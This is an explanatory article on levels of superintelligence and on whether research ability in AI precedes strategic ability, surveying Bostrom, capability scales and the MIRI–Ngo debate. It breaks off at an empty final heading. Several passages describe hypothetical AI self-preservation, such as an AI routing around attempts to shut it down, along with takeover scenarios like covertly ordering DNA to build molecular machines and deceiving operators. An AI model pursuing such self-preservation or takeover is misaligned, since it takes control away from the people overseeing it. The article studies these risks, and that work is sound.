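# Levels of Superintelligence: Research Ability, Strategic Ability and Alignment

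## What superintelligence means and how its levels have been drawn

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Neither term covers a program that excels at only one task, such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

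Both terms describe overall ability, and two parts of it matter especially for what such a system could do to the world. Research ability is skill at producing new science, mathematics, engineering or AI methods. Strategic ability is skill at getting one's way among other agents, which takes predicting people, persuading them, planning over years, gaining resources and adapting to opposition. A person can be strong in one and weak in the other. Whether an AI system could show the same split, and for how long, is disputed, and plans for making AI safe depend heavily on the answer.

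### Bostrom's definition, forms and superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to fix the meaning of "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outperforms even the most gifted people at almost everything, from original work in science to sound judgement and dealing with others. The definition therefore covered both research and social ability from the start. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, he wrote, they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

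Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition that most people now quote, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every area that people care about. He concedes that this wording is vague and that systems with quite different strengths could satisfy it, so he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists today. Bostrom's example is a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. The book differs here from the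 1998 paper, since a sufficiently improved scientific community would now count. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as we are compared with chimpanzees or elephants. Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but are normal in most other respects. Some talents evidently need their own circuitry, and there may be useful talents that no human has.

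Bostrom compares these forms by their direct reach, meaning what a system can do as it stands, and their indirect reach, meaning what it can do once it has built whatever it lacks. Each form could eventually create the others, so they have the same indirect reach, but their direct reach differs. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 online reading group on the book, illustrates this with a search for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. Bostrom suspects that a loosely organised collective would do badly on problems that have many interdependent parts and no steps that can be checked separately. He suggests that these may include strategic thinking, some kinds of art and perhaps some scientific breakthroughs. If he is right, a very large workforce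 of human-level AIs could speed up much research without becoming much better at strategy.

Bostrom has little patience with single scores. Suppose, he writes, that someone established that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. We would still have no idea what it could do, and it might turn out to be a bag of tricks for passing intelligence tests. He prefers to list the tasks that matter for gaining power, and to say that a system has a "superpower" if it excels enough at one of them. There are six:

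- intelligence amplification, or improving AI systems, itself included
- strategizing, or reaching distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, explains that Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

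Bostrom lists strategizing and technology research separately, and this is the part of his list most relevant to the later dispute. Intelligence amplification belongs with technology research, and social manipulation belongs with strategizing. Hacking and economic productivity don't fit neatly into either group, because they are technical skills that, in Bostrom's account, are used mainly to gain resources and escape control.

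Bostrom thought it unclear whether a system could have some superpowers and lack the others for long. He could imagine an engineering AI that designs molecular machines superbly and has no skill in anything else, or a large collective with enormous economic output and no gift for strategy. But he also thought an engineering AI might need broad intellectual faculties just to work out what its users want, foresee how a design will behave outside the simulator and cope with unexpected faults. He added that a system with the intelligence amplification superpower could use it to acquire the others.

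The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, disputed a different link, between intelligence and power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. His objection is strong against anyone who infers power from an amount of intelligence, but weaker against the list of superpowers. Each entry on that list is already something a system does in the world, so one can ask whether a given system can do it.

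### Scales, and what each of them measures

Bostrom's list has no rungs. For those one has to go to later writers, who measure quite different things under similar names.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" in 2023, a grid that rates AI systems by performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the thresholds for general systems. "Competent" means reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means doing better than every human. "Emerging" is the level below these, and Morris and colleagues placed the general systems of around 2024 there. Narrow systems reached much higher levels much earlier. The version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System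 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI, and Apple's Siri as Competent Narrow AI.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that this grid treats every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. The phrase "most tasks" raises another problem, because a system could rank as Expert while failing at nearly every task that involves an opponent, as long as such tasks are a minority of the list.

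Other frameworks add detail at the human end of the scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI, defined as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts from a taxonomy of human cognition. It argues that earlier benchmarks miss much of the breadth of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance. Both frameworks help identify what a roughly human-level system still lacks, but neither is designed to rank systems beyond that level.

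In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scale based on how much time human experts are given for a task. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them, so a one-hour AGI is much weaker than a one-month AGI. A "(t,n)-AGI" beats groups of n experts working together for time t, which extends the scale well beyond any individual. Longer tasks tend to require planning and recovery from mistakes, as strategy does, so the scale partly reflects strategic ability. But it doesn't distinguish between a year spent on a proof and a year spent on an election campaign.

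OpenAI's scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, sorts systems by the kind of work they do. Its five levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Innovators help with invention, and organizations do the work of a whole organization. Of these scales, OpenAI's comes closest to ranking research against something like strategy, because it places invention one level lower. But it is only a sequence of labels. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, objects that scales of this type are descriptive and give no way to test which level a system has reached.

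Chojecki's alternative scores systems on ten axes, including planning, social coordination and self-revision, and combines the scores into an index using a weighted geometric mean, to penalise systems with uneven abilities. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth gets an index of about 0.72, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.82. But the penalty is then the same whichever axis is weak, so a system that cannot plan gets the same index as an otherwise equal system that cannot control a robot. Studying the split between research and strategy therefore requires the ten separate scores rather than the index.

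Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, chose a narrower measure. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned t-AGI because task length may not be the key variable and because it is hard to say, even in principle, how to measure t-AGI. Greenblatt instead used AI research labour acceleration, meaning how many times faster a lab's staff would have to work to match the help they get from AI. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work three times faster. The definition assumes that the company can spend as much on running the AI as it does on salaries, and that it has had some months to fit the AI into its work. The baseline is the AI publicly available in January 2023.

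Labour is only one input to AI progress, so a 3x AI does not triple the pace. Greenblatt's rough calculation supposes that two fifths of progress comes from software and the rest from elsewhere, mainly more hardware. If labour acceleration is Y and a share b of the gain is lost to shortage of computing power, then

overall speed-up = 2/5 × [(Y − 1) × (1 − b) + 1] + 3/5.

With Y = 3 and b = 25%, this gives 1.6. It gives 1.8 if none of the gain is lost and 1.4 if half is lost. For a 10x AI, Greenblatt's central guess is 3.2, which implies a loss of nearly 40%. The loss is larger because staff who work faster wait for computers more often.

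The next level above these is "TEDAI", or top-human-expert-dominating AI. It beats the best human experts at virtually every task that people can do remotely, is at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. After that come "very generally superhuman AIs", about which Greenblatt declines to guess much.

| Level | How it would seem to colleagues | Overall speed of AI progress | Rough t-AGI equivalent |
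|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A fairly junior engineer, though very knowledgeable and fast, who sometimes does really stupid things | about 1.6x | 4 hours |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at a top AI company, somewhat less robust | about 3.2x | 2 days |
| TEDAI | A top expert, with other advantages that put it ahead in virtually all domains | perhaps 15x | over a year |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Far more capable than any human | no estimate | no estimate |

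The scale's lower levels measure only research ability, while TEDAI and any level above it require superiority at virtually everything. In a later comment, Greenblatt regretted leaving out a level for AI that can fully automate AI research, which would probably fall below TEDAI. That level is important because it would describe a system that has replaced the researchers but may still be worse than people at other things.

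The measure is hard to apply to some of the work AI already does. A commenter pointed out that labs use AI to generate training data and grade answers, which staff could not do by hand at any speed. Greenblatt replied that the definition should cover only work that employees do or typically would do, and accepted that this made it less precise. The commenter answered that, under this definition, an AI could score below 2x and still set off very rapid progress by mass-producing training environments, but did not think this very likely in the short term.

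### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give the most concrete recent answer to where superintelligence begins on these scales. They use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is Competent AGI on Morris's grid. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because current models already are.

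Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. In one illustration, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as make up an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI reliably outperforms them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

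The theoretical upper limit is "Universal AI". It rests on a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the report's authors, devised in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore carry more weight. Universal AI is the agent with the highest possible score. No computer can run it, and real systems can only approach it from below. Genewein and colleagues use the score as a picture of a continuum, and they do not try to place AGI or ASI at exact points on it. They add that actual systems may have jagged profiles, far above humans at one task and below them at the next.

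Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI than some others do. Morris's top level requires a system to beat every individual human, and Greenblatt's TEDAI requires it to beat individual top experts. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, between their AGI and their ASI. People who disagree about how near superintelligence is may have different levels in mind.

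How much higher the bar is depends on how much a crowd of experts adds, which is disputed. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, working from four lists of significant advances, estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and attributed the fall to how science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If poor organisation is the cause, ten thousand real experts may achieve far less than a well-coordinated group of that size could. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the bar at the best result a well-coordinated group could hypothetically reach, whether from the ideal team or from the group's single best member.

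The comparison fixes human technology at 2010 because better tools and better education make people more capable. Without a fixed date, humans could match superintelligence at any task by first building a superintelligence and then asking it, which they could not do in ten years with 2010 technology. Greenblatt's January 2023 baseline serves the same purpose. Bostrom also tied collective superintelligence to the early twenty-first century, and observed that present-day humanity comes close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene. Genewein and colleagues considered another test, on which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They set it aside as possibly far more demanding, since people with good AI tools might keep contributing for a long time.

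A fixed standard suits research better than strategy. The difficulty of proving a theorem doesn't depend on what software other mathematicians have, but a negotiator or a general faces the opponents of the day, who may have AI of their own. An AI that could have outwitted any government of 2010 might not outwit one that has comparable AI. Strategic ability is always relative to the opposition, which is why Bostrom measured the superpowers he described against the rest of civilisation.

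### Two abilities on two axes

A definition of superintelligence that requires superiority at everything does not specify which ability comes first. Under such a definition, superintelligence cannot arrive until AI far exceeds humans at both research and strategy. A forecast of superintelligence in 2035 is therefore compatible with superhuman research in 2028 and superhuman strategy in 2035, with the reverse order, or with both arriving in the same month. Anyone planning for the years before 2035 would face very different situations in these three cases.

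The grid below distinguishes the worlds by putting research ability and strategic ability on separate axes. "Strong" means far above the best humans, and "weak" means at or below ordinary human level.

| | Weak strategy | Strong strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak research | A capable assistant | A master politician with no science |
| Strong research | A brilliant laboratory with no political sense | Superintelligence in the full sense |

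The capable assistant drafts, codes and looks things up. People still make the discoveries and the decisions. The chatbots of 2023 belong here.

A system with strong research ability but weak strategic ability could settle open problems in mathematics, design drugs and invent better ways to train AI, but it would plan poorly against people who wanted to stop it. It might misjudge how a board or a ministry would react, or persist with a scheme after its opponents had seen through it. Humans would keep control of the money and the ability to shut the system down, unless they handed over that control.

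The opposite case, a system with strong strategy and weak research, gets less attention. Such a system would invent nothing, but it could read people, build a coalition, run a ten-year campaign and recover when part of it failed. Some writers think these "strategically superhuman agents" are the development to watch for. Their lack of scientific talent need not hold them back for long, because they could get human scientists to work for them. Bostrom makes nearly this point when he says that an AI with the strategizing superpower might arrange to become the focus of the programmers' efforts to build something smarter.

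A system strong in both research ability and strategic ability would have all six of Bostrom's superpowers, and it is what most people picture when they hear the word "superintelligence".

Some cells are less stable than others. Bostrom's notion of indirect reach implies that a strong enough AI researcher could build the strategic skills it lacks, or build a successor that has them. The main views differ on how quickly that would happen and whether anyone would have to ask for it.

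### Misalignment and takeover

None of this would be alarming if AI systems reliably pursued what people want. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out the reasoning that connects misalignment to takeover. The orthogonality thesis holds that cognitive ability is largely independent of final goals, so a very intelligent system may have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The last premise is that a superintelligence that grew out of a self-improving "seed" would be able to bring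 any resources on earth, humans included, under its control. Bostrom concludes that the extinction of human civilisation is a plausible default outcome if machine intelligence improves itself explosively.

The argument applies to goal-directed systems, which choose actions for their expected outcomes. It also depends heavily on the premise about power, where a system's position on the grid matters. A takeover-capable system is one that could carry out a takeover if it tried, given its resources and access. Because the definition includes access, the same model might be takeover-capable with control of a company's computers and harmless without it.

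An AI might be takeover-capable without being strong in strategy, as a scenario in Bostrom's book illustrates. He credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. An AI works out how to design proteins to order, has commercial laboratories make the DNA, and pays or tricks someone into mixing what arrives in the post. The mixture becomes a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom observes that only the scientific steps need superhuman ability. A human came up with the plan, and people deceive strangers online every day. Bostrom offers the story only as an illustration, and its chemistry is conjecture. But it bears on how long AI might be able to do very valuable research before it becomes takeover-capable. If a large enough scientific advantage can make up for ordinary cunning, weak strategy alone does not guarantee any such period.

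## The view that scientific and strategic ability arrive together

The most pessimistic view of how research ability relates to strategic ability comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Yudkowsky and several of his colleagues accept that an AI can be superb at one narrow task, as Deep Blue was at chess, but they think science powerful enough to change the world's situation is different. They argue that a system capable of such science can, by default, also plan against people, so nobody should count on having the scientific ability for long without the strategic one.

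Much of the case comes from a Discord conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, which MIRI published in full. Ngo, who proposed the t-AGI scale two years later, expected AI to be far beyond humans at alignment research, meaning research on making AI do what people intend, before it was far beyond them at seeking power. Yudkowsky disagreed and tried to explain why. He asked readers not to treat any one of his replies as his main argument, because what he says depends on where the other person is stuck. The conversation therefore moves back and forth between topics. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) sets out a similar argument in order. Barnett and Gillen both worked at MIRI but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

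### Science as a search for plans that survive surprises

Barnett and Gillen consider AI that could speed up projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer about thirtyfold, at which point the AI would be doing 97% of the work. They call such projects "hard", by which they mean three things. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of actions succeed. The task is outcome-oriented, so people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. Working out how to bake a cake, for example, is more outcome-oriented than following a recipe. And the obstacles are novel and diverse, so nobody can list them beforehand.

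Some of those obstacles are people. In one of Barnett and Gillen's examples, the designer of a fusion rocket has to test the steel and then renegotiate with the supplier or find another one, depending on the results. Projects this large already require a little strategic ability, although bargaining over steel takes far less of it than outmanoeuvring a government.

A system that can finish such a project cannot have memorised an answer to every obstacle. It has to store the outcome it is after and compute a way round each obstacle as it turns up. Barnett and Gillen call a system like this approximately consequentialist, which is close to what "goal-directed" means. They define a consequentialist goal using mutual information (MI), a measure of how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another. If a stands for the system's early actions, s for the later state of the world and g for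 whether the goal was achieved, then

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε,

where ε is a very small number. Once an observer knows how things turned out, learning how the system got there adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. A constraint such as "always follow this procedure" has the opposite pattern, because the observer can judge it from the actions and early events, and the final state adds almost nothing. Many tasks mix the two. In chess, the legal moves are constraints and checkmate is a consequence. Barnett and Gillen don't claim that the AI would pursue its goals optimally, only well enough to finish hard projects, and they allow that constraints might hold it back.

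Nate Soares of MIRI made the same point about "wanting" in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He uses the word to describe behavior, not feelings. An AI wants a target "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps returning to that target whatever obstacles it meets. People might similarly start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Soares thinks it almost a tautology that success at long, surprising projects requires this kind of wanting. He adds, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the AI was trained on. The AI would then try to get around an attempt to shut it down, as it would any other obstacle.

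This is the most secure part of the case, partly because the claim is so modest. Barnett and Gillen infer that an AI which has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another "in roughly the same reference class". The rest of the dispute is about whether a political obstacle, such as a hostile ministry, is in the same class as a technical one, such as a cracked weld.

### Why the planner would not stay inside science

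Yudkowsky usually illustrates this view with cars. Training a system to drive red cars very well will also make it able to drive blue cars, because whatever training finds for red cars will be very close to what driving blue cars requires. Developers might get a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to, and its refusal would be a success of alignment.

On Yudkowsky's account, research and strategy are both searches for actions whose consequences in a complicated world score highly. A scientist looks for an experiment that will separate two hypotheses, and a campaigner looks for a speech that will change how people vote. He thinks the danger comes from the work itself rather than from the psychology of whatever does it. He imagines a malfunctioning time machine, with no mind, that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. It would be at least as deadly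 as a scheming AI, because killing the machine's builders would in fact lead to more paperclips.

Ngo tried to separate planning from acting by proposing a planner that only answers questions about hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be somewhat safer. But anyone who gave it the actual world as its hypothetical would have the dangerous planner, without changing the system itself. Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators is lethal.

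His evidence that one kind of training yields both abilities comes mostly from human evolution. Evolution selected people for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, not for nuclear physics, yet the same brains went on to build reactors. He observes that there is a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He also cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which generalised more widely, from a simpler design, than even he had predicted in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many fields.

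In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what it would take to invent nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky said the mental steps included discarding the generalisations that had guided earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. A system would have to do this in unfamiliar fields, where a billion practice examples would be impractical to simulate. He then asked why something that powerful would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself. By contrast, he said, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, lacks both the concepts that nanotechnology would need and the machinery for inventing them.

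The human evidence is a single case. According to Yudkowsky, competition with other people helped to make our ancestors general thinkers, and science came as a by-product. On this account a strategist can become a scientist, but the view needs a system trained for science to become a strategist, which follows only if training for science reaches the same core. Yudkowsky also accepted a difference that Ngo raised between human evolution and AI training. Very little knowledge passes through the genome, so each human has to learn almost everything afresh, and this pushed humans towards generality in a way that AI training may not. Yudkowsky concedes that he has never managed to convey what the shared core is. He suspects that people would need homework exercises to see it, and he hasn't worked out which ones.

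Yudkowsky's claim is about which kinds of mind current methods will produce first, and he accepts that the abilities could be separated in principle. He says a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build almost any kind of mind. He counts a narrow AI nanotechnology engineer that never grasps the larger picture containing humans as one of the more plausible miracles, though he doesn't expect to get it. His view can therefore be tested, at least late in AI development. He said that nanotechnology from a system too shallow to notice humans would surprise him about as much as learning that frontier mathematics is harder than nanotechnology.

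### Pivotal acts

The argument so far covers only the most ambitious science, and plenty of useful research is less ambitious. Yudkowsky thinks such research won't be enough, because whoever is ahead will need to perform a "pivotal act", a feat that stops other developers from destroying the world with their own AI. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he supposes that, at best, only a very few actors will have AGI for between three months and two years before too many others have code that will destroy the world if someone turns its intelligence up far enough. The pivotal act has to happen within that time. His stock example is to build self-replicating molecular machines and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He uses the example to indicate how much power such an act would take, not as a proposal.

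Yudkowsky knows of no pivotal act that a weak system could perform, and he doubts one exists. If a plan for saving the world were easy to find and people could carry it out, they could do so now, without AI. If the plan is hard to find, the system that finds it must understand many complicated things about reality and steer through them accurately. Such a system is dangerous unless it is aimed exactly right.

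Ngo offered two candidates. AI might monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might produce arguments and demonstrations of the danger that frighten world leaders into holding back progress. Yudkowsky answered that monitoring strict enough to work is politically unachievable, and that AI contributes little to it. He said that producing sufficiently compelling arguments amounts to superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst skill to have to make safe.

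Ngo's preferred candidate was alignment research. Yudkowsky objected that this would require AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considers more dangerous than designing molecular machines. People could trust an AI with the job only if it were already aligned. Barnett and Gillen likewise know of no way to survive a careless developer's AI without a powerful, aligned one, though they say they would welcome being wrong.

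The weak point of this argument is its assumption that people can already do anything they could do with more help. Some tasks remain undone because there are too few people to do them. A million tireless engineers of ordinary ability, which is roughly Bostrom's collective superintelligence, might rewrite the world's insecure software or inspect every large computing centre without needing any idea that a human couldn't have. Whether that would be pivotal depends on cost and politics as much as on cognition. Soares, who moderated the conversations, came to treat this as a separate disagreement. After the session on nanotechnology in Ngo and Yudkowsky, he identified two big points of difference, which were whether "deep generality" is a good concept that quickly turns harmless systems into frightening ones, and how easily politics or harmless AI could end the period of danger. Someone could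 accept the whole argument about red and blue cars and still think that weaker systems will be enough to end that period.

### The chess objection

The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from scientific to strategic ability. A chess program optimises very hard and wins however its opponent moves, so it counts as wanting checkmate by Soares's test, and he uses the example himself. Yet the program can only respond to moves, so it does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board or unplugging it. More computing power makes it better at chess but no better at preventing these interruptions, because training rewarded only what helped inside the game.

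Critics of MIRI's view think that much of science could work the same way. If developers train a system to produce explanations and designs, and reward it for their scientific quality but never for what happens once people use them, the simplest thing for it to learn is how data relate to good answers. Predicting how the world will react to those answers would be extra work for no extra reward. On this account, an AI that designs a fusion rocket from general principles could be fairly safe, even if an AI told to get the rocket built would not be.

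Defenders of the view can accept all of this about chess, because the game is closed. Its rules are easy to write down, so developers can confine the search to legal moves, and a player needs no knowledge of anything beyond the board to win. Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 that formal mathematics might be closed too. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a system might become superhuman at proving theorems by memorising many shallow patterns and searching very widely. He said he would switch to that line of research at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world. AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are therefore broadly compatible with his view. They fit less well with Barnett and Gillen's, since their list of hard projects includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alongside the Apollo programme.

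Ngo and Yudkowsky identified three ways in which empirical science differs from proving theorems. People have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a proof. A system doing science has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model that world. On most interpretations of "doing science", it also has to devise experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects.

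The last two differences also count against the safe rocket designer. A design is good if the rocket flies when built with the metal the factory will make, and nobody can write a checker for that as they can for a proof. A sufficiently good simulator might replace real-world tests, but nobody has one for the hardest problems, and building one would take experiments. Medicine is similar, because researchers can define a cure only by what happens to the patient.

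Alignment research is open in all these ways, and its subject is AI itself. Barnett and Gillen describe its goal as building a more powerful AI that does novel science faster than humans, with confidence that it will do what it is told and choose not to disempower humanity irreversibly. They expect this to require new mathematics, large experiments on AI systems and engineering on the scale of today's biggest models. Only the mathematics resembles chess. The rest involves building and testing minds, and a system that studies how an AI might deceive its supervisors has to think about deceiving them. MIRI considers alignment research the worst possible subject on which to rely on an AI's ignorance of the outside world.

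The main kinds of research can be placed roughly as follows.

| Kind of research | What decides whether an answer is good | Closed, like chess? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving formally stated theorems | A proof checker | Yes |
| Prediction from large existing datasets, such as protein structures | Data held back from training | Mostly |
| Engineering inside a trusted simulator | The simulator | As far as the simulator is accurate and leaves people out |
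| Explaining observations that the system had no part in producing, such as old particle-collider data | Fit with the data, and human judgement | Partly |
| Experimental science and engineering, such as new drugs or nanotechnology | What happens in the world | No |
| Alignment research | How powerful AI systems behave, and whether people can trust the evidence | No, and its subject matter includes minds and deception |

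Yudkowsky accepted something like the fourth row. He said that science on observations the AI had no part in causing would be more dangerous than mathematics, but maybe less dangerous than active science. However, he saw no pivotal act that needed only this kind of science. He also said that if nanotechnology posed only the same kinds of challenges as protein folding, people could perhaps build it safely with AlphaFold's successor.

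The reply therefore works against the claim that science in general is like chess, but it doesn't show that scientific ability brings strategic ability. A system that plans chemistry experiments has to model reagents and instruments, and it could do that superbly while knowing nothing useful about government ministers. Ngo argued that a system can have a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world, and that good science needs much less of this ability than running a company does. Yudkowsky thought that the amount mattered less than the underlying facilities. He said that asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking it for a hundred million. His answer is good if planning depends on one general facility, but poor if planning against people takes separate knowledge and practice that laboratory work does not supply. Neither of them had evidence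 in 2021 that could settle which is true.

### What follows for strategy

If this view is right, there is no usable period when AI can do decisive research but can't yet take over. Yudkowsky did expect some delay, guessing in 2021 that the world would have roughly human-level AGI for less than five years before it had AGI that would destroy the world if someone scaled it up. But he couldn't think of anything that a system barely smarter than a human could do in that time to make the world safe.

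If the two abilities arrive together, developers could not plan to have AI solve alignment for them, because the first system able to solve it would already be dangerous. They also could not rely on trial and error. They can learn from weaker systems, but a single mistake with the first dangerous one may be fatal. Barnett and Gillen think that first attempt would go badly by default, because training that rewards outward behaviour leaves much about a system's goals unspecified. They think a safe system is possible but unlikely with current methods.

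So either alignment has to work before the first such system runs, or nobody should build it. Proposed alternatives tend to be versions of one or the other. A reviewer of Soares's essay accepted that long projects and wanting go together, but still listed three ways to avoid disaster. An AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put that first when it conflicts with its other wants. It might want things in a way that never makes turning on people attractive. Or developers might decline to build systems that pursue long projects on their own, and keep humans in the loop. The first two are kinds of alignment, and the third is a way of not building the system.

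MIRI now argues against building superintelligence. Its current statement, *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025), warns that if researchers build it with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Its definition of superintelligence, like Bostrom's, covers both research and strategy, so the link between them gets less scrutiny than it did in 2021. MIRI expects weak AIs to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, but thinks AI is unlikely to stay for long at about the level of the best human scientists. It points to Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

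This argument from speed leads to the same advice, because even if research ability comes first, strategic ability may follow too soon for anyone to use the gap. Go is a favourable example for this argument, though. Chess programs took decades to progress from competent play to beating the world champion, and Yudkowsky himself told Ngo that the range between ordinary and outstanding human ability had turned out a little wider than he had thought.

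MIRI concludes that only an aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. It wants nobody to build superintelligence at least until a scientific consensus exists that it can be done without destroying humanity, and has proposed an international treaty to that end.

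## The view that AI will be useful for research before it can take over

MIRI's conclusion holds only if there is no usable period between the first AI that can do decisive research and the first that can take over. Richard Ngo thinks there could well be such a period, and so does Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. AI could then do very valuable research before it can take over, and people could use it to prepare for later systems. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have built their plans for aligning superintelligence around this idea.

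### Science as the easier target

In Ngo's version of the argument, an AI that does groundbreaking science might be much worse at taking power than at science. Ngo doesn't expect such an AI to be narrow in the way Deep Blue was, and it might know plenty about people and institutions.

The main reason for this view is that evolution long favoured people who were good at forming alliances, reading rivals and getting their way, but hardly favoured scientific talent. Our species dominated the planet long before anyone could state the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Human scientific ability is therefore a fairly low bar for AI to reach, while human political ability is a high one, so an AI as good as Einstein at physics should be much easier to build than one equally gifted at taking over the world. Training may widen the difference, since developers train AI intensively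 in mathematics and code but have no reason to train it to seize power.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, that one shared core produces both scientific and strategic ability. The two views are partly compatible, because a shared core could give an AI scientist some strategic ability, as Yudkowsky thinks, and still leave its strategy far behind its science, as Ngo thinks. The remaining disagreement is about how far its strategy would lag and for how long.

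Ngo accepts that the comparative argument eventually stops applying. Once AI is general enough, it could take over easily even if taking over is its weakest skill, just as a boxer who is better at chess than at boxing may still be able to knock out everyone in the room. The argument therefore applies only to the first systems that can do some decisive piece of research.

In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed how far AI could get in science with little general intelligence. Ngo compared AI with a person at the tenth percentile of human intelligence, who has whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack but is very unlikely to contribute to science. He expected AI to pass that person at research before it reached AGI. He thought it would then be odd for AI's progress to stop between that person and Einstein, since the two have brains built in almost the same way. Yudkowsky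 suspected that AI without much general intelligence would stall below even the low end of the human range. He also wouldn't count well-reviewed papers as evidence, because he thinks many human papers only rearrange scientific sentences. Ngo pointed out that this made their disagreement harder to test.

AI has since far surpassed that level, especially in mathematics. Yudkowsky's guess can be right only if today's systems already have considerable general intelligence, in which case general intelligence has existed for a while without a takeover. Either way, the open question is how useful the "shallow" kind of AI gets before something dangerous happens, as Soares pointed out at the time.

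### Help with alignment before the danger

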